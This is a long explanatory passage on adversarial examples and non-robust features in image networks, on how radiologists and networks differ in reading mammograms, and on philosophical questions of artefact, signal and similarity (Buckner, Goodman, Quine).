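The argument also assumes that networks trained on ordinary photographs use the patterns, not just that they can learn them from an unusual training set. That assumption seems safe, since the alterations change the answers of such networks.

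### Whether the patterns predict anything

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, along with replies. One concern was that visible features might have leaked into the alterations. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an alteration can move by 0.1. Random labelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the alterations then move each image slightly towards its new label. This creates a correlation of about 0.1, which a network can learn from.

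Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured leakage with a simple model that used only ten provably robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the images with random labels, where guessing gives 10%, but only 6.8% when trained on those with labels shifted by one. Leakage therefore accounts for some of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels, perhaps more than this simple model could detect, but Goh found no sign of it in the 43.7% from shifted labels.

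Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network had merely picked up what the old one had learned. Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this description. They point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying the old one's weights. It must be picking up features instead, and it would do badly on real photographs if those features did not predict anything.

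Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He calculated alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary alterations fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his alterations, the resulting network labelled only 2.5% of test photographs correctly. He also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. The task has a simple and very robust rule, but the network memorised the wrong labels, and a tiny change to the images could then flip nearly all its answers.

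Ilyas and colleagues had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they accept Nakkiran's counterexample. But his figures also show that the preference for fragile patterns in their experiment depends on how one alters the images. When he ran the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel, instead of on the total change, the new network gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the moved label 40.4% of the time. The fragile patterns still had some predictive value, but the network followed the visible content more.

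Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether alterations that fooled the original also affected the copies. If an alteration did, it had probably changed a feature in the data, since all the copies had learned from the same data. About 64% of successful alterations barely affected the copies when each colour value changed by at most one level, compared with 0.2% when the limit was eight levels. So the weakest alterations mostly exploit the quirks of one network, while stronger ones mostly exploit predictive features.

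Proponents of a more recent theory accept that the alterations contain predictive information but dispute the earlier account of what they change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An ordinary image activates few features, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose interference adds up to a strong false signal for "deer". *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise describes attacks as producing combinations of features that never occur in natural images.

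On this account, the noise-like pattern may simply activate ordinary features, and photographs of deer need not contain it. Gorton and Lewis found that small artificial networks generally became easier to fool as they packed more features into 20 units, and that adversarial training reduced the packing. Their evidence from a real image network, ResNet-18, is indirect, because they could not control how much its features overlapped. They suggest that training on mislabelled images works because the alterations carry traces of useful features, but they did not test this. If they are right, the mislabelling experiment still shows that the alterations carry useful information, but not that this information is foreign to people.

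### Whether people really miss them

Ilyas and colleagues formally define non-robust features only by what happens to them under small changes. They also describe these features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and Buckner takes the term to mean incomprehensible, but brittleness does not make a feature incomprehensible. A hairline fracture may be just a few brightness levels darker than the bone around it. A radiologist can see it, but an adversary who can change each pixel by a few levels can erase it or draw one on a healthy bone. Conversely, one hospital's X-rays might be 20 levels brighter than another's, a robust difference that a radiologist who adjusts the brightness of every image would never use.

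The definition also covers quite different kinds of features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for useful but fragile features in the simplest case, where a feature is a weighted sum of pixels. The robust usefulness of such a feature is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with the size of the allowed change to the image. Among the main patterns of variation in photographs of trucks and frogs, Goh found that the fine-grained ones were both less useful and less robust. No pattern was clearly both useful and fragile on its own, but Goh found two ways to build features that were.

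An *ensemble* adds up many fragile features that are each nearly useless, like the pixels in the striped X-ray. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. A *containment* mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, someone could add a large multiple of an irrelevant fine pattern to the brightness of the lungs. The mixture would still predict the disease, and a small change could flip it, but all its predictive value would come from something people can see.

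Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits containments, but point out that these could not have produced the 43.7% accuracy. The alterations would have flipped only the useless part of a containment, so the new network would have learned to connect the visible part with the wrong label. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, he argues, every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all the natural data.

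Even the patterns that networks use in the experiment may be less foreign to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns that mean nothing by themselves but belong with larger ones that people recognise, much as a few strands of fur belong to a coat. Some other detail is hidden only because it is too faint for people to see. Networks given only the fine detail in ImageNet's photographs have classified half of them correctly, out of 1,000 categories. The filtered photographs looked plain grey to people, but increasing the contrast made the detail visible. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another case of networks learning from data that seem meaningless to people, but it also shows that people may miss a feature only because its contrast is too low.

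The mislabelling experiment included no human participants. It relied on the fact that an altered cat still looks like a cat, which shows that the cat's shape outweighs the fragile patterns when people judge the picture. People might still give the patterns a little weight, and the mistakes they make when they see altered pictures only briefly suggest that they sometimes do.

### Whether the regularities are real

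In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter test. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods, not just when a network learns from labels. They made one set of images containing mainly fragile features and another containing mainly robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways. One method used labels, and the other three had the network match different versions of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the objects from each network's internal numbers, and divided that accuracy by what the same method achieved with natural images.

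In the worst of the four cases, the CIFAR-10 images with robust features kept 79.1% of the natural accuracy, and those with fragile features kept only 30.7%. The fragile features worked well when networks learned from labels but poorly otherwise. Alterations that fooled one network tended to fool others trained by the same method, even those with a different design, but they seldom fooled networks trained by another method. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are more like shortcuts tied to one kind of training than like real features.

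Their results show that these features are not generally informative, but "not real" is too strong. A blood marker for one illness is real even if it is useless for describing the rest of the body. They had extracted the features from a network trained on labels, so it is not surprising that methods without labels made little use of them. Learning a faint stripe does little to help a network fill in missing patches, even if the stripe identifies a disease perfectly.

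A pattern can also be real without being a property of the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* allows for fragile features that are artefacts of the dataset, which would still predict the labels of test photographs gathered in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues partly addressed this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that differs somewhat from the original. On it, the networks trained on mislabelled images scored 55% when the labels were random and 44% when each label was moved to the next class, so the patterns also exist outside the original test photographs. But they could still come from the animals, the cameras or the way people choose and store pictures.

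The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its usual summary, namely that networks can use faint patterns that predict labels in new photographs, and that people rely on those patterns little if at all. The experiment does not settle whether people are unable to see the patterns or whether the patterns belong to the objects.

### What carries over to medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the mislabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope images of tissue. In all five, networks trained on altered images with random labels did clearly better than chance on normal images. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.2% for tissue types, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% for pneumonia on chest X-rays, compared with 50%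 for guessing.

Mouton and colleagues did not run the stricter version with fixed labels, so leakage of visible features may have raised these figures. For pneumonia, that version would swap the two labels throughout, so a network that classified images by their visible content would score below 50%. The team also shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the fine structure a radiologist would look at. Their results therefore cannot show whether networks find fragile but useful patterns in bone or tissue at full resolution.

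Mouton and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions they had degraded with noise, blur, changed contrast and similar faults. Accuracy on degraded retinal scans rose more, from 27.7% to 60.9%, although pneumonia was an exception. Hospitals differ in their scanners and settings, so a network that relies on fragile patterns may do well where its developers trained it and badly elsewhere. However, the faults were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not test images from other hospitals.

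The role of the human observer does not carry over from photographs to medicine. People labeled the images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by looking at them, so what they could see was enough to determine the answer. A fragile pattern in a photograph of a deer can give a network another way to reach the label, but the network cannot use it to discover that an animal is a deer when everyone who looked carefully thought it was a dog. The experiments on photographs therefore could not have produced a discovery about animals, however well the networks had done.

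Medical labels often come from outside the image, such as from a biopsy, a blood test or what happened to the patient years later. The image may therefore contain information about the label that no one has ever read from it, so a real discovery is possible. But it also means that people often can't check a network's answer by looking at the image. Anyone can see that a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, but if a slight alteration to an X-ray changes a network's answer from "diabetes" to "no diabetes", a radiologist cannot tell from the X-ray which answer was right.

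Doctors may also have missed medical features that are robust. The fat deep in the trunk that may help reveal diabetes on a chest X-ray could be a large, robust feature that radiologists have had no reason to assess. Adversarial training of the diabetes network would help show whether it is. If the AUC stayed near 0.84, robust features would be enough to predict the disease, and researchers could look for them in properties that people can see and measure. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because the network might have stopped using fine bone structure or detector noise, or might just have found the remaining features harder to learn.

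## Radiologists and networks reading the same mammograms

Adversarial training can show whether a network needs fragile features, but it can't be used on radiologists. Blurring the mammograms can test both. If blurring changes only one observer's answers, the radiologist and the network probably rely on different features. If it changes both observers' answers, the result is harder to interpret, because a blur removes many features at once and each observer may have relied on different ones.

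Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, used this method, called a perturbation test, on mammograms, the breast X-rays that doctors use to screen for cancer. They argue that knowing exactly what a perturbation removes is more important than making it realistic. Images from another hospital would be a realistic challenge, but they differ in so many ways that researchers could not tell which missing feature caused a drop in performance.

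### Ten radiologists, five networks and nine levels of blur

The researchers took 720 screening exams from New York University's collection, each with at least four images. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer, 356 had a benign finding, and the rest had never needed a biopsy. Ten radiologists read every exam and said whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. The researchers also ran five networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, on the same exams.

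There were nine levels of blur, from none to severe. The filter weakens each pattern in the image according to its spatial frequency $D$, and keeps this fraction of its contrast:

$$M = e^{-D^2/2D_0^2}$$

The cut-off $D_0$ sets the strength of the blur. With a cut-off of one cycle per millimetre of breast, ripples 2 mm apart keep 88% of their contrast, those 1 mm apart keep 61%, and those 0.5 mm apart keep 14%. The eight blurred levels had cut-offs at wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm.

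The networks judged every exam at all nine levels of blur. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a level chosen at random, because a radiologist who had seen a sharp version might remember it when judging a blurred one. As a result, most combinations of radiologist, exam and blur level had no reading. One radiologist might also, by chance, get the hard cases heavily blurred while another got them sharp.

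Makino and colleagues dealt with this by modelling each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, which statisticians call a Bernoulli variable. The chance that reader $r$ calls case $n$ malignant at blur level $s$ is

$$p = \sigma(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g})$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $g$ is the type of lesion. Nobody observes the four terms directly. The researchers estimated them from the answers:

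- $b_g$ is how readily readers call this type of lesion malignant in general.
- $\mu_n$ is how suspicious this particular case looks.
- $\gamma_{s,g}$ is the effect of this level of blur on this type of lesion.
- $\nu_{r,g}$ is the habit of this reader, who may be more or less inclined than others to call such lesions malignant.

Suppose the first, second and fourth terms are −1, 2 and 0.5. Without blur, they add up to 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of the answer "malignant". If blurring contributes −1, the chance falls to 62%. The model can therefore separate the effect of blur from the difficulty of the case and the reader's tendencies, and it can estimate the readings that never took place.

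The researchers then examined $\gamma$ itself, which shows whether blurring makes readers less inclined to call a lesion malignant, rightly or wrongly. They also measured how well the answers separated malignant cases from the others, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two distributions. If 80% of malignant cases and 30% of the others score above some cut-off, and no other cut-off gives a bigger gap, the statistic is 0.5.

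### Specks and soft tissue

Microcalcifications are tiny deposits of calcium that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Blurring made both radiologists and networks less confident about these and worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. The radiologists got worse at this under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks held up under mild blur and kept getting worse under severe blur. Makino and colleagues say that they cannot conclude from this whether the two use different features, which seems right, because further blurring can do little more harm once a radiologist can no longer see the specks.

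The other group, soft tissue lesions, consists of masses, areas that are denser than in the other breast, and places where the tissue looks pulled out of shape. For these lesions, blurring again hurt the networks on both measures but had almost no effect on the radiologists. Earlier research had found that radiologists can see blurring from about 0.4 mm of movement, and the result holds without the three levels below that, so it can't be explained by the blur being too slight for them to notice. Makino and colleagues conclude that networks and radiologists use different features for these lesions, and suggest that the networks' preference for texture over shape may be part of the reason.

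This difference disappears when the two types of lesion are put together. An invented example shows how. Suppose there are 50 cancers of each type, and each side finds 40 of each when the images are sharp:

| | Microcalcifications found, sharp → blurred | Soft tissue lesions found, sharp → blurred | All cancers found, sharp → blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 40 → 20 | 40 → 40 | 80 → 60 |
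| Networks | 40 → 30 | 40 → 30 | 80 → 60 |

In the last column of the invented example, blurring appears to affect radiologists and networks equally because opposite differences in the separate groups cancel out. The two also looked similar when Makino and colleagues pooled their own data. They call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within groups vanishes or reverses in the pooled data. One side can do better in every group and worse overall only if the two sides have different mixtures of cases, so that could not happen in the invented example. In both cases, the remedy is to choose the groups on medical grounds and analyse them separately.

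### Networks that learned from blurred images

The networks had trained only on sharp mammograms, so they might have failed on blurred ones because the images were unfamiliar, not because the blur had removed anything essential. The result for soft tissue therefore doesn't show that networks detect signs of cancer in fine detail that radiologists miss.

Makino and colleagues therefore trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. For soft tissue lesions, these networks separated malignant cases from the others about as well as the original networks did on sharp images, even when the blur was severe. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, and the networks still did worse when the blur was most severe.

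The original networks did depend on fine detail in soft tissue cases, since their predictions changed when it was removed. But networks trained without that detail could do about as well, so whatever it conveyed about cancer was largely available in coarser features too. For instance, the sharp edge of a mass may convey much the same information as its general outline. If the fine detail contained an important sign of cancer that existed nowhere else, networks trained without it should have done clearly worse. They did so only for microcalcifications, whose fine detail radiologists already look for.

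The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks and radiologists can rely on different features, but weak evidence that radiologists overlook a medical signal. It does not rule out such a signal, because a redundant feature can still be a real property of the tissue, and with only 30 cases of malignant soft tissue lesions, the experiment could have missed a small contribution from fine detail.

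That number also limits what we know about the radiologists. Ten radiologists reading 30 such cases give 300 readings, or about 33 at each of the nine levels of blur, compared with 150 at each level for the networks. "Almost no effect" on the radiologists could therefore be a modest effect that the data were too few to reveal. The radiologists also answered only yes or no, whereas the networks gave probabilities. A radiologist whose confidence in a cancer drops from 90% to 70% will probably still say yes.

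To make the comparison fair, Makino and colleagues compared each side's performance on blurred images with its own performance on sharp ones, never directly with the other side's. They also repeated the experiment with a second network design. The main design zooms in on suspicious regions but processes one image at a time, while the second processes several images together but doesn't zoom. The results were similar, so neither of these features explains the difference. However, both designs date from around 2019, and newer networks might rely more or less on fine detail. Blurring also tests only one kind of difference, so it could miss disagreements about contrast, position or asymmetry between the breasts.

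### Outside the regions that radiologists marked

The researchers also tested which parts of the image contained the fine detail that the networks used. Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams without any blur. Whenever they judged a breast malignant, they marked the most suspicious parts of each view with up to three boxes. The researchers then blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image, and gave these images to the networks that had trained on sharp ones.

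For microcalcifications, mild blurring inside the boxes did about as much harm as blurring the whole image, so at that level of blurring the networks relied mainly on the regions the radiologists had marked. For soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the boxes did about as much harm as blurring the whole image, and blurring inside them did much less. Makino and colleagues infer that the fine detail the networks used for these lesions may be scattered across the breast.

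That is the most suggestive finding in the paper, but two things weaken it. The area outside a few small boxes is much larger than the area inside, so blurring it removes far more detail. The networks in this test had also never trained on blurred images. Unfamiliarity caused most of their difficulty with soft tissue lesions in wholly blurred images, and images blurred everywhere except in a few boxes are no more familiar. Testing networks trained on partly blurred images would show how much of the scattered detail they need.

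The instructions to the radiologists matter too. A radiologist told to mark the most suspicious places will do so even if part of the evidence was a general impression of the whole breast. Other experiments indicate that radiologists form such impressions.

### What radiologists get from half a second

Karla Evans, a psychologist at the University of York, and her colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Some of the images contained subtle masses or distortions. *Finding cancer in mammograms* gives the results as $d'$, the difference between an observer's average impressions of abnormal and normal images, divided by how much those impressions vary. A $d'$ of zero is chance. The radiologists reached about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and up to about 1 after two seconds, which under the usual assumptions corresponds to AUCs of 0.69 and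 0.76. People without training could not tell the abnormal images from the normal ones. After half-second views, Evans also asked the radiologists to click where the abnormality had been, and they did no better than chance.

If the radiologists had just happened to glance straight at the lesion, they should have known where it was. Evans and her colleagues concluded that the radiologists were responding to something spread across the image, which researchers call the gist. In a later study, radiologists did better than chance even when they saw only the opposite breast of a woman with cancer, where no disease was visible.

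Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, also included mammograms taken before the cancer was found. They showed 23 breast specialists 200 images of single breasts for half a second each, and asked them to score each image from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). The median AUC against normal mammograms was 0.81 for breasts with a current cancer. It was about 0.65 for both the opposite breast and earlier mammograms on which a sign of the cancer is visible in hindsight. For earlier mammograms with no visible sign, the median was 0.56, and 20 of the 23 specialists had an AUC above 0.5.

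A score of 0.56 indicates a very small effect, but a few odd images do not seem to explain it, since it remained after Brennan and colleagues removed the two highest-scoring images. The groups also did not differ significantly in breast density, which could have served as a diffuse cue. Confounders can affect people as well as networks, though. The normal images were all earlier mammograms, whereas the images of cancers and opposite breasts were current, so a change in equipment or technique could have helped radiologists tell those two groups from the normal images. Such a change is less likely to explain the results for the earlier mammograms.

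Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, again found a weak but real signal, and no consistent difference between a glimpse and unlimited viewing. The signal is unreliable in individual radiologists. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists scored the same images on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, only 13 of them reached 0.6 or better between their own two sets of scores, and agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

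Nonetheless, first impressions seem to contain information that careful reading misses. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that these impressions add to the evidence that both people and machines get from detailed inspection. Brennan and colleagues also cite studies of women whom radiologists had called back because they felt something was wrong but could not point to it. These women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely as others to develop large, aggressive cancers over the next three to ten years.

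So people, too, use diffuse cues that they cannot locate or name. The networks that Makino found drawing on tissue outside the marked regions may be doing something that radiologists also do, perhaps more consistently and with different features. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that measurements of texture over the whole mammogram can predict what radiologists will say after a glimpse. To help find out what the cue is, researchers could check whether the same measurements predict a network's answers.

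### Newer comparisons of features

More recent research on mammography has compared the features themselves. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) describes 203 measurements based on wavelets, short ripples that register how strongly brightness varies at a particular scale and direction. The researchers used these measurements to distinguish normal from malignant cases, then replaced them with 2,048 numbers from inside a ResNet-50, keeping everything else the same. The network's features did better on single images, but the two sets showed no statistically detectable difference for whole patients. The most useful wavelet measurements also fitted the categories radiologists already use to describe these images.

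This shows that plainly defined measurements can sometimes do as well as a network's features. The ResNet was a fairly weak baseline, however, because it was trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and not adapted to mammograms. A network trained on breast images might detect something that the 203 measurements leave out.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) examines networks trained on mammograms by matching each neuron's responses to the closest concept on a list of named concepts. A network trained on mammograms learned substantially more mammography concepts than one trained on other images, and some neurons specialised in a single recognisable thing, such as breast implants. Networks therefore learn some of what radiologists look for. But the method can only match neurons to concepts on the list, so it would miss a feature that has no name, or label it as the listed concept it most resembles.

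### Training models on how experts look

Another approach is to reduce the difference by teaching a model to examine images as an expert does. Most of this research concerns pathology, where doctors look for disease in thin slices of tissue. A digital slide can contain billions of pixels, and a cancer may occupy a tiny part of it. Zhi Huang of the University of Pennsylvania, who leads one of the projects, compared the task to a helicopter search in which the crew scans the landscape first and then goes in for a closer look (Live Science, *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, 2026).

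In *Pathology-CoT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recorded how eight pathologists moved around 137 lymph node slides while looking for bowel cancer that had spread. The raw recordings averaged 257 changes of view per slide and were too long and messy to train on, so software reduced them to two kinds of action. An "inspect" meant that the pathologist stayed on an area for more than a second or moved slowly across it, and a "peek" was a quick zoom to full magnification. The researchers trained one model to predict which regions of a new slide a pathologist would examine. A second, general-purpose image-and-text model then described each region and gave a diagnosis.

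This guidance raised precision (the share of positive answers that were right) by 11.8% and recall (the share of cancers found) by 17.9%, averaged over several general-purpose models, compared with looking once at a small version of the whole slide. Guidance from a senior pathologist's actual movements helped about as much. On 321 slides from Sweden, the system found 97.6% of the cancers, but more than a third of its positive answers were false alarms. Without guidance, the general-purpose models chose scattered regions that had little in common with those the senior pathologist examined.

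Huang told DeepTech深科技 in *对话宾大黄治* (2026) that his group has since extended the recordings to 16 pathologists and about 1,028 minutes, but has not yet studied why pathologists differ in their viewing habits. Other groups record eye movements directly. Nan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pathologists' eye movements in *Deep learning quantifies pathologists’ visual patterns for whole slide image diagnosis*, and *Measuring and predicting where and when pathologists focus their visual attention* (2026) describes a model that predicts the order in which pathologists will look at parts of a prostate slide. The model's developers hope it could help trainees learn where to look.

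These models imitate where experts look, but two observers can study the same patch of tissue and rely on different features in it, so perturbation tests are still needed. The recordings also don't show why a pathologist stopped at a given place. Wang and colleagues had an AI model draft the reasons, using the pathologist's spoken comments where there were any, and asked two other pathologists to check them. The checkers left more than 80% of the text unchanged, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced the checkers. If the original pathologist stopped because of a vague feeling that something was wrong, the training data might well contain a clear explanation unrelated to that feeling.

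A model that explains each step is easier to check, but *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cautions that its explanations may not match the computation behind its answer. A model that imitates experts by examining only the regions they choose will also not find new signs of disease in the tissue they skip. If Evans and her colleagues had shown radiologists only the breast with the tumour, they would not have learned that the other breast also contains information.

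## Signal, noise, artefact, confounder and discovery

A network that examines tissue that experts usually skip may find real information about disease there, as radiologists did in the breast opposite a tumour. It may also detect the grain that a particular X-ray machine leaves in its images. Either can predict disease in a hospital's stored images, so accurate predictions do not show which one the network is using.

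Buckner thinks that discussions of such patterns have considered only signal and noise, and have left out a third category, the artefact. Unlike noise, artefacts can predict well, but they are not properties of the object that we necessarily want to track. Researchers at first assumed that adversarial examples worked because networks had fitted random noise in their training images. Ilyas and colleagues then showed that many of the patterns involved predict the labels of new photographs. Buckner calls it too hasty to conclude from this that the patterns are signal, meaning real properties of the things in the pictures, because they could be artefacts.

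Outside science, an artefact is something people have made, such as a tool. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimenters sometimes use the word for results that do not reflect the natural phenomenon they are studying. Buckner's examples show how such results can still be informative.

### Patterns that predict without belonging to the object

A photograph taken towards a bright lamp may show streaks and discs of light, called lens flare. The flare indicates where the lamp is and how strong it is, but its shape and colour depend as much on the width of the lens and its filters as on the lamp. Nobody in the room would have seen the discs. Lens flare rarely misleads us, because we know what causes it.

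In Buckner's second example, from his own experience, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on a favourite cycling route in Germany reliably gave him a migraine aura, a blind spot that spreads into a jagged, shimmering arc and passes in 30 to 45 minutes. He had no visual migraines anywhere else while in the country, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. The arc came from his visual cortex and was not part of the forest, but a real property of the forest, the way its trees broke up the light, had triggered it.

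The third example is mathematical. A Fourier series approximates a repeating signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies. Take a row of pixels that crosses equally wide stripes, alternately of brightness 100 and 200. With $n$ waves, the approximation is

$$f_n(x) = 150 + \frac{200}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \dots + \frac{\sin (2n-1)x}{2n-1}\right)$$

where the bright stripe runs from $x = 0$ to $x = \pi$. Smooth waves cannot reproduce a sudden jump exactly, and the sum overshoots just beside it. With three waves, it peaks at 209.4, with ten at 209.0, and with a thousand at 208.9. More waves push the peak closer to the edge, from a sixth of the way across the stripe with three waves to a twentieth with ten, but its height settles at about 9% of the jump. On the dark side, the sum dips to about 91 in the same way. This is the Gibbs phenomenon.

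The overshoot shows exactly where the edge is, and someone who knows the 9% rule could calculate the size of the jump from it. But it misrepresents the brightness beside the edge, since no part of the stripe is brighter than 200. Whether it does harm depends on which of these one wants to measure.

Buckner suspects that networks produce their own artefacts, in addition to any that the camera leaves in the picture. Early networks that generated images left faint checkerboard patterns in them, which came from the step size of one operation and contained some information about where edges lay. Engineers found the cause and changed the operation. For networks that classify images, Buckner argues by analogy and does not demonstrate a case. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found also work on networks of different designs, so they are less likely to be by-products of one design. However, an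 artefact of something all these networks share would also transfer.

### Real patterns that people cannot see

Buckner uses the example of birds to argue that predictive patterns people cannot see are not always artefacts. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, whereas many birds have four, and plumage that looks uniformly dark to us may have strong contrasts for them. These contrasts may matter a great deal when a bird chooses a mate.

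*Himalayan black bulbuls (Hypsipetes leucocephalus niggerimus) exhibit sexual dichromatism under ultraviolet light* (Hung, Yeung and colleagues, 2017) examines a bird from Taiwan whose males and females look the same to people. The researchers determined the sex of 112 live birds from DNA, then used a spectrometer to measure how much visible and ultraviolet light ten parts of each bird reflected. They put the average measurements for each sex into a model of bird vision. According to the model, the birds themselves could tell the sexes apart by the beak, legs, tail and flight feathers.

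The differences between the sexes were small. The beaks differed significantly in hue, but the feather measurements taken together did not differ significantly, so the feather result could be luck. The evidence from other species is broader. *Light matters* cites a survey in which 92.8% of 139 songbird species with apparently identical sexes differed in colour, according to a model of this kind. That share depends heavily on how large a difference one assumes a bird can notice. In the Amazonian birds that *Light matters* itself examined, doubling this threshold cut the share of species with a detectable difference from about 82% to 27%. Behaviour supports the general point more directly. *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (2020) reports that trained wild hummingbirds could distinguish mixtures such as ultraviolet with green.

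Hung and colleagues also measured 37 museum skins, some less than five years old, and found that their colours had faded. In the skins, the model picked out the breast and belly as differing between the sexes, which it had not done in live birds. That difference may come from preservation. A person looking at the birds would have missed both this difference and the one in live birds' beaks, so being invisible to people doesn't show whether a pattern belongs to the animal. The spectrometer helped because it measures reflected light without relying on human vision, and the researchers could use it to compare dead birds with live ones.

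### Grue emeralds and evolved similarity

Even a pattern that belongs to the object may be a poor basis for prediction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time, say the year 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules imply different colours for an emerald first observed in 2100.

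Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to make it suspect. Suppose we define "bleen" as blue if observed before 2100 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so they would need a date to define our word. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that we have long used it in successful predictions. Buckner points out that this entrenchment might be a historical accident.

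The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that natural selection has shaped our sense of similarity, which makes two green emeralds seem more alike to us than a green one and a blue one. Creatures whose inductions always fail have, in his words, a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

This explains why we find green natural, but is a weak reason to expect green emeralds after 2100. Everything green that our ancestors came across was also grue, so selection could not have favoured one expectation over the other. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, discusses a different objection, that bad reasoning can help an animal survive. A hiker who mistakes boulders for bears is often wrong but lives longer than one who mistakes bears for boulders. Scholz replies that science can correct such errors, as it did when biologists stopped classing dolphins with fish. He thinks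 our successful concepts work because they capture some of nature's structure, and that usefulness to our ancestors can't explain this on its own.

Quine, too, describes science as moving away from our inborn sense of similarity towards a theoretical one, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012). Two things are more alike in this theoretical sense the more easily one could replace the other in the "cosmic machine" that science uncovers.

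Which images a neural network treats as similar depends on its training data and loss function. Buckner asks whether this kind of similarity might be another starting point for science, and perhaps in places a better one. His example is protein folding, where networks have predicted shapes much more accurately than scientists' formulas. He speculates that they do so by using patterns spread along the whole protein chain that people cannot grasp. Quine defended human judgements of similarity on evolutionary grounds, but our ancestors' survival did not depend on predicting protein shapes or reading X-rays. His defence therefore gives us little reason to prefer our own judgement about protein folding or the texture of bone in an X-ray.

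The network's measure of similarity has no such history and comes only from the images it learned from. The pneumonia network that relied on which hospital an X-ray came from had a problem much like grue. In its training data, "looks like pneumonia" and "looks like a Mount Sinai X-ray" coincided often enough that learning either would lower the loss, and they stopped coinciding only with patients from Indiana. People would never have thought of grouping chest X-rays by hospital to find pneumonia, and in this case they would have been right.

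### What an unfamiliar medical feature may be

"Artefact or discovery" is too coarse a choice for medicine. A feature that no clinician recognises may be any of the following:

| Kind of feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Chance pattern | It matches the outcome in the available images by luck and does not predict it in new ones. |
| Processing artefact | The imaging or the processing produced it, and it is not a property of the patient. |
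| Trace of a confounder | It predicts the outcome only because another factor, such as the hospital, is associated with both. |
| Trace of treatment | It results from what doctors did because they knew of the illness or suspected it. |
| Stand-in | It predicts the outcome only by revealing something already known, such as the patient's age. |
| Known sign, seen more finely | It is a property doctors already use, measured more precisely than they can manage by eye. |
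| New biomarker | It is a measurable property of the body that indicates a disease, a risk or a biological state, and nobody had used it for that. |

Some of these categories overlap, because "artefact" describes where a pattern comes from and "confounder" describes why it predicts an outcome. The grain in an old X-ray machine's images is always an artefact, but it predicts brittle bones only if the hospital uses that machine mainly for elderly patients. A network can also combine several kinds of feature into a single score.

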